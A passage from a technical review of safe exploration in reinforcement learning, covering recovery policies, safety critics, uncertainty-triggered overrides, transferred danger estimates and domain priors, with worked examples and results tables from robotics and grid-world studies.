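The two settings also determine how early the warning comes. With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a crash certain to happen in five steps has a value of 0.33 and triggers the override, while one six steps away has a value of 0.26 and does not. The settings used in a maze task, 0.5 and 0.15, give only two steps of warning. A higher discount gives an earlier warning, but if it is too high, the critic marks so many states as risky that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart.

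The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so its estimates account for later rescues. A proposed action counts as too risky only if the recovery policy would probably fail to save the robot afterwards. A better recovery policy therefore lets the task policy explore more.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In four, the agent moves around obstacles or through a maze, and in the other two, a gripper must pull one block out from among others without toppling any. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. Over ten seeds, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The early draft, which used three seeds, reported a range of 2 to 80. Most of the competing methods used the same critic and recordings, so the advantage came mainly from having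 a separate policy to act on the warnings.

The score combines successes and violations, which a user might value differently. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations gets the same score, 10, as one with 9 successes and no violations. In the block task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the next best method but scored higher because it had fewer violations.

The physical test used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL scored three times higher than the next best method, but the test included only three runs and two other methods: an agent with no safety mechanism and one with a Lagrangian penalty.

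The remaining violations had different causes on different tasks. In the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control during at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it, perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of them, because the critic had failed to detect the danger.

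The researchers produced the failures themselves, mostly with simple scripts that drove the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the surgical robot, they recorded 6,000 steps, including 649 violations. For the block task without a moving obstacle, they recorded 20,000 steps, including 363 violations, but the method still performed well with only 1,000 steps, or about 18 violations if the proportion was the same. Skipping this preparation did far more harm than freezing the critic and the recovery policy once the task had begun. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a new recovery policy for each environment. They suggest that data from other tasks in the same environment could be used instead of these recordings, but they did not test this.

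### Why overrides distort learning

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the robot carries out a different action from the one the task policy proposed. For example, the task policy may propose driving forward, but the robot reverses. If the robot records only that it reversed, the task policy never learns what follows from proposing to drive forward, and it may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore records the outcome of reversing under the action "drive forward", as if the environment had turned one action into the other. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

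Even with relabelling, the task policy is trained only to maximise reward. If an override doesn't reduce that reward, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing dangerous actions. Goodall and Belardinelli identify this feature of Recovery RL as important when reward and safety conflict, and in RECREG they include safety in the task policy's update.

Recovery RL learns off-policy, so it can use actions from any source. On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the policy they are updating chose every action in the data. Suppose that in a dangerous state the policy drives forward with probability 0.9 and reverses with probability 0.1, and one parameter θ sets the probability of reversing through the logistic function. The update multiplies each result by the slope of the action's log-probability with respect to θ, which is 0.9 for reversing and −0.1 for driving forward.

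If both actions earn a return of 1, the policy should not change. Updates from its own samples average to zero, because 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. If a recovery policy always reverses instead, every sample pushes θ by 0.9 towards reversing, even though reversing is no better than driving forward. If both actions earn −1, every sample pushes the policy away from reversing. PPO first subtracts its estimate of the expected return, which reduces the error only as far as that estimate is accurate.

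The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each action by its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. But many recovery policies are deterministic: they output one exact steering value and have no probability density to divide by, so the weight is undefined.

### How SafeExplorer corrects the update

In July 2026, Daneshmand and colleagues published a correction that does not use the recovery policy's probabilities. SafeExplorer, their modification of PPO, has no safety critic. A designer defines a safe region by the robot's height and tilt, and the recovery policy controls the robot whenever it is outside that region. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* describes a similar trigger for legged robots and compares the recovery policy to training wheels.

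The corrected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau)\sum_t m_t\,g_t\Big]$$

J^mix is the expected return with both policies in use, and r(τ) is the total discounted reward of attempt τ. For each step t, g_t is the slope of the action's log-probability under the task policy, as in the example above, and m_t is 1 if the robot is inside the safe region and 0 if it is outside. The formula works because the probability of an attempt is a product with one factor for each action and one for each response of the environment. θ affects only the factors for actions that the task policy chose, so the recovery policy's factors disappear from the derivative.

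Steps taken under the recovery policy still count towards r(τ). SafeExplorer gives no task reward for these steps and penalizes falls, so a task policy that repeatedly needs rescue receives less reward. This gives the task policy some incentive to stay out of danger.

The gradient is correct for the two policies acting together, but not necessarily for the task policy acting alone. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the two expected returns differ by at most 2r_max β/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1%. They start with a small safe region and enlarge it during training, so that the task policy gradually chooses more of the actions.

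The correction did not help by itself. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the version with only the corrected gradient earned the lowest reward of any variant. Leaving out the recovery steps removes bias, but it also removes most of the information about what happens at the edge of the safe region. To make up for this, SafeExplorer uses the reward actually earned during recovery, rather than a learned estimate, to calculate the value of the state where recovery began. It also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

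### When the recovery policy is unreliable

Daneshmand and colleagues ran ten seeds on each of three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training. The Recovery RL entry uses a version adapted to PPO, so it does not test the original off-policy method.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
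|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no recovery policy | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The Ant's recovery policy was weak because a strong penalty on large movements during training limited how forcefully it could correct a stumble. When the researchers tested it from states that a trained task policy had reached, it recovered 70% to 91% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the other two robots.

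With this recovery policy, the adapted Recovery RL fell more often than PPO did without one, and its average reward was 76, compared with 2,698 for SafeExplorer. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which the agent keeps entering dangerous states, the recovery policy keeps failing to rescue it, and the agent never learns to avoid those states on its own.

Selective imitation broke the cycle. SafeExplorer reached the researchers' success threshold on all ten seeds, while no variant without the success filter reached it on more than two. With the recovery policy switched off after training, the Ant still earned a reward of 3,124, so it had learned to stay upright on its own. But on another simulated robot, Walker2D, recovery policies that were too poor led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the agent from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring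 how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it in training.

The table excludes falls that occurred while training the recovery policies. The researchers trained a separate recovery policy for each robot by reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from heavily randomised positions, so these falls came from the policy's own trial and error. If they are included, the reduction in falls relative to PPO shrinks from a factor of 255 to 21 on HalfCheetah, from 43 to 2.0 on the Ant, and from 21 to 2.8 on Go1.

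For the Ant, this implies roughly 18,000 falls during preparation. CPO had 838 falls in total and needed no preparation, though it earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward. The approach therefore makes most sense if the recovery policy can learn in a simulator, where falls do no damage, or if several training runs can reuse it. The researchers did not test whether one recovery policy could serve different tasks.

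### Overriding when the critic is uncertain

A learned critic is least reliable in situations its training data did not cover, and it may rate them as low-risk. *SEVI*, published in October 2026, has the critic also estimate how uncertain it is about an action's risk. The recovery policy takes over if either the estimated risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold.

To measure the uncertainty, the critic outputs four numbers that describe a probability distribution over its own estimate. One of them, m, gives the risk. The other three give the uncertainty:

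$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

Here ν and α grow with the amount of supporting evidence, and β reflects the spread of the data. If β is 1 and α is 3, raising ν from 1 to 4 lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.125. The test on a physical robot used thresholds of 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. With these thresholds, SEVI overrides an action with a risk of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.50, although a check on risk alone would allow it.

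The physical task was to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Each method trained for three sessions of three hours. All three versions with an override used the same recovery policy, so they differed only in what triggered it.

| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 71% | 56 |
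| Override on risk, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Override on risk, SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| Override on risk or uncertainty, SEVI's critic | 83% | 15 |

The new critic made little difference until the rule also used the critic's uncertainty, which roughly halved the number of unsafe events. The benefit was smaller in two simulated tasks. Compared with the ordinary critic, unsafe events fell from 220 to 154 when the robot had to pull a block out of a stack, and from 358 to 310 when it had to place a nut on a peg.

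The critic became less accurate when the scene changed. It detected 82% of unsafe attempts in the original USB set-up, but only 57% with unfamiliar objects nearby and the cables rearranged. It was still better overall than the ordinary critic, whose detection rate fell from 58% to 51% and which raised far more false alarms in the changed scene.

People supplied most of the safety knowledge. They recorded 200 remote-control rescues for the USB task and 150 for each simulated task, and each task had its own recovery policy. On the physical robot, they also marked by hand when each failed attempt went wrong. Setting the thresholds took another 50 failed attempts per task, close to the 56 unsafe events in a session with no override. The preparation is therefore worthwhile only for longer or repeated training, or if people can stage the failures gently.

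*SEVI* also handles overridden steps differently from Recovery RL. It stores the action that the robot carried out without relabelling it, which its off-policy learner can accept. SEVI reached its 83% success rate this way, whereas Recovery RL did badly without relabelling. The study did not compare results with and without relabelling, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

### From racing to recovery

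In the three methods so far, the recovery policy learns from failures or near-failures in its own environment. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) instead first trained a policy to race, aiming for a controller that could regain control of a skidding car. Racing drivers skid on purpose to take corners faster, so the researchers hoped the policy would learn to handle a skid along the way.

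The researchers trained the racing policy in a simulator, with a reward for progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it. The policy learned to drift without any instruction. The researchers then kept the network that chooses the actions, replaced the one that estimates future reward, and increased the randomness of the actions so that the policy would explore again. They trained it for another 50 million steps, starting from random skids on a straight lane. The new reward was +100 for regaining control, −50 for leaving the lane and −0.01 for every step. Regaining control meant meeting seven conditions at once, including a sideways slip of at most about 4 degrees and a heading within about 5 degrees of the lane.

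The test used 294 starting states, many of them far more extreme than any in training. The simulated car could slip by up to 80 degrees in the test, compared with 20 degrees in training.

| Controller | States recovered, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Stanley (conventional path tracking at constant speed) | 38 |
| Model predictive control (plans ahead with a simplified car model) | 43 |
| Trained on recovery only | 94 |
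| Trained on recovery only, with wider starting states | 87 |
| Trained on racing only | 95 |
| Trained on racing, then on recovery | 109 |

The policy trained only on racing recovered as well as the one trained specifically to recover. It did especially well in states where the car was rotating into a worse skid, which had often occurred while it was cornering. A policy trained on both tasks recovered from another 14 or 15 states, a modest gain reported without any measure of spread. Practising recovery from a wider range of skids did not produce the same benefit. The combined policy was slower, averaging 0.74 seconds per successful recovery against 0.45 for the policy trained only on recovery, partly because its successes included harder states.

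Ilie and colleagues then tested the combined policy against the Stanley controller on a real one-tenth-scale car, in 179 runs split between the two. The policy recovered from every easy skid, compared with 70% for Stanley. The recovery rates were 97% and 13% for medium skids, and 50% and zero for hard ones.

The simulator generated the skids, so no person had to supply examples of failure. The policy carried over from one task to the other, but under favourable conditions, since racing and recovery shared the same car, observations and controls and differed only in the reward and starting states. When the car changed from the original simulation to the physical model, the researchers fitted the simulator to the new car and trained both stages again from scratch. They tested the policy only as a finished controller and have not yet used it to protect another policy that is still learning.

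## Estimates of danger learned on one task and used on another

An agent can also reuse a safety critic on a new task without having a recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The agent first practises a source task where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, and trains a critic to estimate the probability of failure. It then uses the critic to rule out risky actions while it learns the target task. This can work only if similar actions are dangerous in similar situations in both tasks.

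### Pre-training the critic

On the source task, the agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for making progress. The variety helps because the critic needs examples of many dangerous situations. The critic learns by reducing the average squared error

$$J(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat Q_\psi(s,a)-\big(I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\bar Q(s',a')\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

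where ψ stands for the critic's weights, I(s) again marks failures, and Q̄ is an older copy of the critic, which keeps the target value from shifting at every update. Suppose a walking robot is upright, the discount γ_safe is 0.7, and the older copy puts the risk one step later at 0.5. The target value is then 0.35. If the critic's current estimate is 0.2, the update raises it towards 0.35. Over many updates, high estimates spread backwards from the falls to the steps that led to them.

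The critic's estimates depend on the behaviour it learns from. If the data include the random movements from the start of training, the critic can rate even a cautious action as risky, because reckless actions often followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent attempts, in which the agent was already avoiding actions that the critic rated as too risky. Among the permitted actions, the agent tends to choose those just below the risk threshold, so that the critic has plenty of data near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

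On the target task, the agent starts with the policy from the source task. At each step it samples several candidate actions, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring those with a higher probability under the policy. If none are left, it takes the least risky candidate. In the experiments, this usually steadied the robot but stopped it from earning much more reward in that episode. The policy update also includes a Lagrangian penalty on estimated risk, so the policy learns to propose fewer risky actions. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, the agent gets six steps of warning before an inevitable failure.

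### Failures on three tasks

In the "drunk spider" task, an agent whose movements are partly random has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer detour. The Minitaur, a simulated four-legged robot, practises running at 0.3 metres per second and then has to learn to run at 0.4. A simulated robot hand practises rotating a cube a quarter turn and then has to rotate it an eighth of a turn further without dropping it.

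With SQRL, the spider fell 1% of the time while learning and the Minitaur about 5%. The Minitaur fell about three times as often with plain SAC. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but learned to turn it better with plain SAC. Srinivasan and colleagues show the running totals of failures only as curves, so exact counts are not available. Plain SAC had also practised on the source task, so practice alone cannot explain the difference. The figures leave out failures on the source task, where the Minitaur trained for 500,000 steps, as many as on the target task.

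The threshold controlled how much risk the spider took. With a threshold of 0.05 the spider took the detour, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) reports that, on other tasks, a SAC agent with a tuned penalty for violations performed better than both SQRL and Recovery RL. The researchers suspect that their SAC did well because it adjusted the randomness of its actions automatically. SQRL's advantage over SAC may therefore depend partly on how well the SAC agent is set up.

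Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout learning on the target task. But the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover every state and action the agent will meet. The second assumption is difficult to satisfy when the target task is harder. The Minitaur may well reach states at 0.4 metres per second that it never reached at 0.3, and the critic has no training data on how dangerous those states are.

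### The same state under a different policy

Even in a familiar state, a critic can be right about one policy and wrong about another. Its estimate covers the current action and everything the agent is likely to do afterwards. Suppose the floor-crossing robot is in a long passage lined with hazards and hits one with probability p at each step. The risk of continuing is

$$Q=\gamma_{\text{safe}}\big(p+(1-p)\,Q\big)=\frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,p}{1-\gamma_{\text{safe}}(1-p)}$$

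With a discount of 0.7, a clumsy policy with p = 0.2 has a risk of 0.32, and a skilled policy with p = 0.02 has a risk of 0.04. If the threshold is 0.1, a critic trained on the clumsy policy will keep the robot out of the passage even after it has learned to steer. The robot then collects no new data there, so the estimate never improves. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a critic trained on the skilled policy will let a robot with a clumsy policy enter the passage.

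In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the first error to that of a beginner driver who has gone off several narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are too dangerous to use. They argue that Recovery RL has this problem because its critic evaluates a task policy that has not yet learned to avoid danger. They evaluate the recovery policy instead.

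In an environment without randomness, a perfect recovery policy would let the critic clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. States the agent can escape from would have a risk of 0, and dead ends, from which no policy can escape, would have a risk of at least γ^(H−1) if failure always follows within H steps. With a discount γ of 0.7 and H = 5, that minimum is 0.24. The critic would also no longer depend on the task policy, so Zhang and colleagues expect that other task policies could use the recovery policy without retraining it. The recovery policy has to be good, however. With one like the Ant's, which often failed to prevent a fall, the critic would mark many more states as unsafe.

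A critic can also misjudge actions because its training data contains too few examples of them. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, showed this with a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A critic trained only on the behaviour of a cautious safety policy had little data on the movements needed for the task. When the researchers used it to correct an unsafe lift, the robot moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. Drawing half of the critic's data from a task policy reduced the violations, but an agent facing a new task does not yet have such a policy.

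### Predicting the number of steps to danger

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, give the policy an estimate of danger but do not use it to block actions. They train a network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict how many steps remain before the agent next reaches an unsafe state. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps, up to a limit called the safety horizon. In Safety Gym, the horizon was 80 steps and each range covered four, so the network output 20 probabilities.

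At the end of each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps that passed before a violation, or with the full horizon if there was none. The loss for one state is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct range. Suppose the robot has been in a similar state 100 times, and it reached a hazard within four steps in 30 of them, in five to eight steps in 20, and not at all in the other 50. The ideal output is then 0.3 for the first range, 0.2 for the second and 0.5 for the last, whereas a safety critic would output a single number.

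The algorithm adds the 20 probabilities to the sensor readings that the policy receives as input. Mani and colleagues wanted to prevent a common problem in which early penalties make an agent too cautious to learn its task. In a small grid world, an agent without safety information learned to avoid the water by stepping back and forth near its starting point. With the distance to the nearest water added to its input, the agent learned to reach the goal.

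The learned representation helped even without transfer. In PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task, it mainly sped up learning. Over five seeds, it raised CPO's final reward from 6.3 to 11.6 and lowered the cost rate over training by only 7%. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, it reduced drops during training by 28%.

The model learns from the agent's recent experience under many versions of its policy. In a comparison, this worked better than using data from the current policy alone. Srinivasan and colleagues had found the opposite for their critic, which became too pessimistic when it learned from a wide mix of policies. One likely reason is that a filter removes a safe action when the estimate of its danger is too high, whereas a policy that only takes the estimate as an input can learn to give it less weight.

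### From pressing buttons to reaching goals

To test transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the model on PointButton1, Safety Gym's button-pressing task for the Point robot, and then used it on PointGoal1. They transferred only the representation in some runs and the policy as well in others. They either froze the model or kept training it on the new task. All versions used CPO.

| Transferred | Model on the new task | Result |
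|---|---|---|
| Representation | Frozen | Learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO, but ended below a representation trained on PointGoal1 from scratch |
| Representation | Fine-tuned | Ended about level with a representation trained from scratch, and met the cost limit sooner |
| Representation and policy | Frozen | Learned much faster than CPO with only the policy transferred |
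| Representation and policy | Fine-tuned | Learned faster still, and kept to the cost limit better |

When the policy started from scratch, the frozen representation helped at first but limited the final result. Mani and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hazards are distributed in the two tasks. Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage, so the old estimates worked best as a starting point. They report these comparisons as learning curves for a single pair of tasks, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

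Mani and colleagues also had to give the two tasks a common input format. The tasks contain different types of object, each with its own lidar channel, so their inputs have different lengths. The researchers merged the channels into one reading that gives the distance to the nearest object in each direction and a label for its type. The direction of transfer, from buttons to goals, was also favourable because the button task already contains hazards like those in the goal task. The study did not test the opposite direction, in which the robot would meet moving obstacles and wrong buttons for the first time.

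The representation can also miss distant dangers. If a robot enters a long one-way track that ends in a hazard, the model treats the start of the track as safe because the hazard is many steps away, even though the robot can no longer turn back.

### Recognising unsafe states in a grid world

Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, made the estimate of danger independent of the task by leaving the goal and the layout of the grid out of its inputs. Their agent first explored a 10-by-10 grid with one moving obstacle. The researchers labelled the states from which the agent had collided within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise them from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between the agent and the obstacle.

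They then used the classifier in three 15-by-15 grids with new goals and blocked cells. Whenever it flagged a state as unsafe, a handwritten policy took over and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path. With the learning algorithm Q-learning, the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 29% to 6% in the first grid, from 15% to 3% in the second and from 13% to 5% in the third. SARSA, a related algorithm, had even fewer collisions, in 1% to 3% of episodes.

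The result shows that an estimate of danger can transfer well if its inputs describe only the danger. But the obstacle moved the same way in every grid. Unlike the ordinary agent, the handwritten policy could also wait in place, and some of the reduction may come from that extra action. Entezami and colleagues warn that a suitable practice environment or safe policy may be hard to design for more complex tasks.

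### When danger looks different

Broader tests of transfer have had mixed results. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compared agents trained directly on difficult tasks with agents transferred from related settings. Transfer did not improve results in the Point Goal task. In Reacher Reach, all but one of the algorithms exceeded the cost limit after transfer. Transfer helped in Walker Pathway, where agents trained directly were so cautious that they earned less reward than the cost limit allowed. These experiments transferred whole agents, not just estimates of danger, but they show how much the outcome can depend on the task and the algorithm.

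An estimate can also go wrong when the hazards stay the same but the robot moves differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that uses a fixed model of the robot's motion to predict the next state. After the motion changed, the safety score for the predicted state at one point dropped to about 0.5, while the score for the state the robot actually reached stayed close to 1. The safety mechanism then corrected actions that needed no correction. A critic that took the action as an input instead of using the fixed model was more reliable.

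### A pre-trained critic that falls behind

Fine-tuning an outdated critic may work less well than training a new one from scratch. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained a critic to estimate future reward, rather than danger, on 64 simulated tasks in which a robot picks up household objects. At each decision, the robot's fixed policy generated 32 short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest estimate.

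The researchers then continued to train the critic on new tasks, some with familiar objects in new scenes and some with new objects, and compared it with a critic trained on those tasks from scratch. The pre-trained critic started with a much higher success rate, but the one trained from scratch caught up after one round of data collection and training, and then overtook it. This happened with both familiar and new objects. One possible cause, which Korniak and colleagues did not test, is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes less able to learn.

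The study measured how often the robot succeeded, not how safe it was, so it is only indirect evidence about safety critics. If they behave the same way, a pre-trained one would still help in the first episodes, when a new policy is likely to be most dangerous. A new task critic can catch up by learning from failed attempts to pick up a spoon, but a new safety critic has to learn from falls and collisions. Where those are expensive, a pre-trained safety critic could be worth having even if a new one would eventually be more accurate.

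## Learning which actions were bad in every earlier task

The safety critics in the previous section learned from labelled failures. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues tried to do without such labels by comparing several tasks in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A robot that delivers parcels in a building should turn left for some destinations and right for others, but driving into a wall is a mistake whatever the destination. An action that was bad in every earlier task will probably be bad in the next one too.

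The agent must first solve several source tasks that have the same states, actions and physics and differ only in their rewards, for example in where the goal is. For each solved task, the agent keeps a Q-function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. The method combines these Q-functions into a new one, the prior, which steers exploration away from bad actions on the target task. The description below follows the 2020 revision of the method, except where it mentions the 2019 version.

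### Scoring an action across several tasks

For each source task i, the algorithm compares an action with the best one available in the same state:

$$A_i^*(s,a)=Q_i^*(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q_i^*(s,a')$$

An action's undesirability is the gap between its expected return and that of the best action. In the main grid experiment, reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall earned −1 and left the agent where it was, and every other step earned −0.1. With a discount of 0.95, an agent three steps from its goal can expect a return of 0.71 from the best move, 0.44 from a move in the wrong direction and −0.33 from driving into a wall. The undesirability is 0.26 for the wrong direction and 1.04 for the wall.

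The 2019 version used the raw gap and counted it only for the worst action in each state. The revision scales the gap so that a source task with large rewards does not outweigh the others.

Next, the algorithm checks whether the tasks agree. It converts the undesirability values w₁ to w_N into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures how even the shares are with the normalised entropy:

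$$w_i'=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},\qquad H=-\frac{\sum_i w_i'\log w_i'}{\log N}$$

H is 1 if the action was equally bad in all N tasks, and falls towards 0 as one task accounts for more of the total undesirability. The algorithm multiplies H by the average undesirability and selects the action if the product exceeds a threshold t. The table shows this calculation for four source tasks, with undesirability on a scale from 0 to 1.

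| Undesirability in the four tasks | Entropy | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Selection depends almost entirely on the average, because the entropy lowers the score by just 9% even when an action was bad in only one task. The method is meant to find actions that were bad in every task. With a threshold of 0.35, however, it selects an action that was terrible in two tasks and ideal in the other two, but misses one that was mildly bad in all four.

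The cause is the softmax, which turns a difference between 1 and 0 into a ratio of only 2.7. Dividing each value by the sum of the values would have given an entropy of 0 for the last row and 0.5 for the second. The problem was smaller before the revision, because raw gaps can be much larger than 1. An action with a gap of 5 in one task and none in the others has an entropy of 0.09 and a score of 0.11. Scaling made the tasks comparable, but it also made the test for agreement much weaker.

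Karimpanal and colleagues used thresholds of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1 in their three sets of experiments. With only three source tasks, an action that was bad in just one of them scores about 0.30, which is enough to exceed the lowest threshold.

### From Q-values to a prior

The algorithm now needs to know how strongly to discourage each selected action. It does not store the rewards from the source tasks, but it can recover them. If a Q-function is exact, an action's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

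$$r_i=Q_i^*(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i^*(s',a')$$

For the agent three steps from its goal, driving into the wall has a value of −0.33. The collision leaves the agent where it is, so the next state is worth 0.71, or 0.67 after discounting. Subtracting 0.67 from −0.33 gives −1, the original penalty for a collision. The result is the same for a goal on the other side of the building, because the distance to the goal cancels out. The same calculation for a move in the wrong direction gives −0.1, the ordinary cost of a step.

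The pseudo-reward for a selected action is the average of these recovered rewards, weighted by the shares w′ and capped at a magnitude of 1. Every other action gets a pseudo-reward of 0. Ordinary Q-learning then trains the prior Q_P on the pseudo-rewards. The prior can learn from any experience, including what the agent collects while working on another task, so it needs no extra steps in the environment.

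In a simple grid, almost every state has at least one harmless action. The best available future then has a value of 0, so the prior's value for an action equals that action's pseudo-reward, which is −1 for a collision and 0 for a free move. Wrong turns that the filter misses have a limited effect at this stage because they add only −0.1.

The method needs no separate cost signal, but whoever writes the rewards for the source tasks must include a penalty for collisions. The original version of the grid gave a reward of 0 for hitting a wall, and Karimpanal and colleagues changed it to −1 because the old rewards did not suit a study of safety.

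### Rejecting below-average actions

On the target task, the agent sometimes takes a random action to explore. The prior treats an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state:

$$Q_P(s,a)<\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}Q_P(s,a')$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. With probability ρ = 0.95, the agent rejects an unsafe proposal and draws again at random until it finds an action that passes. In the other 5% of cases it skips the check, because Q-learning is only sure to converge if the agent keeps trying every action now and then.

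In a corridor with walls on both sides, the four moves might have values of −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5, so the agent rejects both moves into a wall. The 2019 version rejected only the action with the lowest value and would have allowed one of them.

The averaging rule can reject safe actions in open space, because some action is always below average unless all the values are equal. If all four values are exactly 0, the agent can go anywhere, but a learned prior is never that exact. With values of 0, 0, 0 and −0.01, the average is −0.0025, and the agent rejects the last move just as it would reject a collision.

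Doan, Le and Ta (2025) found that this can stop an agent from learning. They tested the method again on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, using maps with lava and a reward only for reaching the goal. Over three seeds, it had the fewest violations of the methods they compared but earned no reward, because the agent stayed near its starting point. They attribute this to the averaging rule, which flagged actions even in safe states. Their own version first checks whether the state is dangerous. With this check, the agent explored again but had more violations.

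### A theorem about unsafe exploration

Karimpanal and colleagues derive how much the prior reduces unsafe exploration. They define its correctness C as the share of unsafe actions that it recognises as unsafe. If one action in each state is unsafe, the number of unsafe exploratory actions, relative to choosing at random, is

$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|\mathcal A|\,C-1)}{|\mathcal A|-1}$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, a correctness of 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, an agent that explores 1,000 times without a prior will choose the unsafe action about 250 times. With the prior, the agent skips the check on 50 of the 1,000 occasions and chooses the unsafe action on about 12 or 13 of them. On the other 950, the prior rules out a safe action instead of the unsafe one 95 times. The agent then picks from the remaining three actions and chooses the unsafe one about 32 times. The total is about 44 unsafe choices,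 or 18% of the original 250.

A wrong prior can be worse than none, because rejecting a safe action makes the agent more likely to choose the unsafe one. With a correctness of 0, the agent would make about 329 unsafe choices. The prior breaks even at a correctness of 0.25, the share of actions that are unsafe. If two of the four actions were unsafe, the prior would have to recognise more than half of them to help.

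The formula does not count false alarms, on the grounds that they only slow learning. A prior that flags far too many actions can therefore have perfect correctness. The agent that never left its starting area in the MiniGrid test is an extreme example of this slowdown.

Another problem is that the theorem depends on the prior to define which actions are unsafe. In the revision, an action is unsafe if the prior gives it a below-average value, so a fall to 18% is a fall in those actions, not necessarily in collisions. If the source tasks never penalised driving down a staircase, the definition treats it as safe. The 2019 definition had a different flaw, because it classed the lowest-valued action in each state as unsafe, so there was always one unsafe action, even in the middle of an empty room.

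### Tests in a grid, on an island and in Safety Gym

The main test used a 21-by-24 grid with walls, where each move landed up to 0.2 cells off target in each direction. The agent already had the Q-functions for four goals and had to learn to reach a fifth. It trained for 2,000 episodes of up to 500 steps, and Karimpanal and colleagues averaged the results over 10 trials.

They added the prior to ordinary Q-learning and to an algorithm that reuses old policies. Both versions hit fewer walls than the same algorithms without the prior and earned much more reward in the early episodes. The case-based method of García and Fernández, described earlier, started slightly better than both but then hardly improved. These results exclude any collisions on the first four tasks.

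The second environment was the island from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A robot must cross a small island to reach a goal, and the episode ends if it enters the water and breaks. The environment also reports the robot's distance to the nearest water, so that an agent can stay safe from the first episode. A prior built from old Q-functions does not need that signal. Karimpanal and colleagues ran 15 trials on the island and three in Safety Gym, where a table of Q-values does not work because states are continuous. They conclude that the prior made exploration safer in both discrete and continuous environments.

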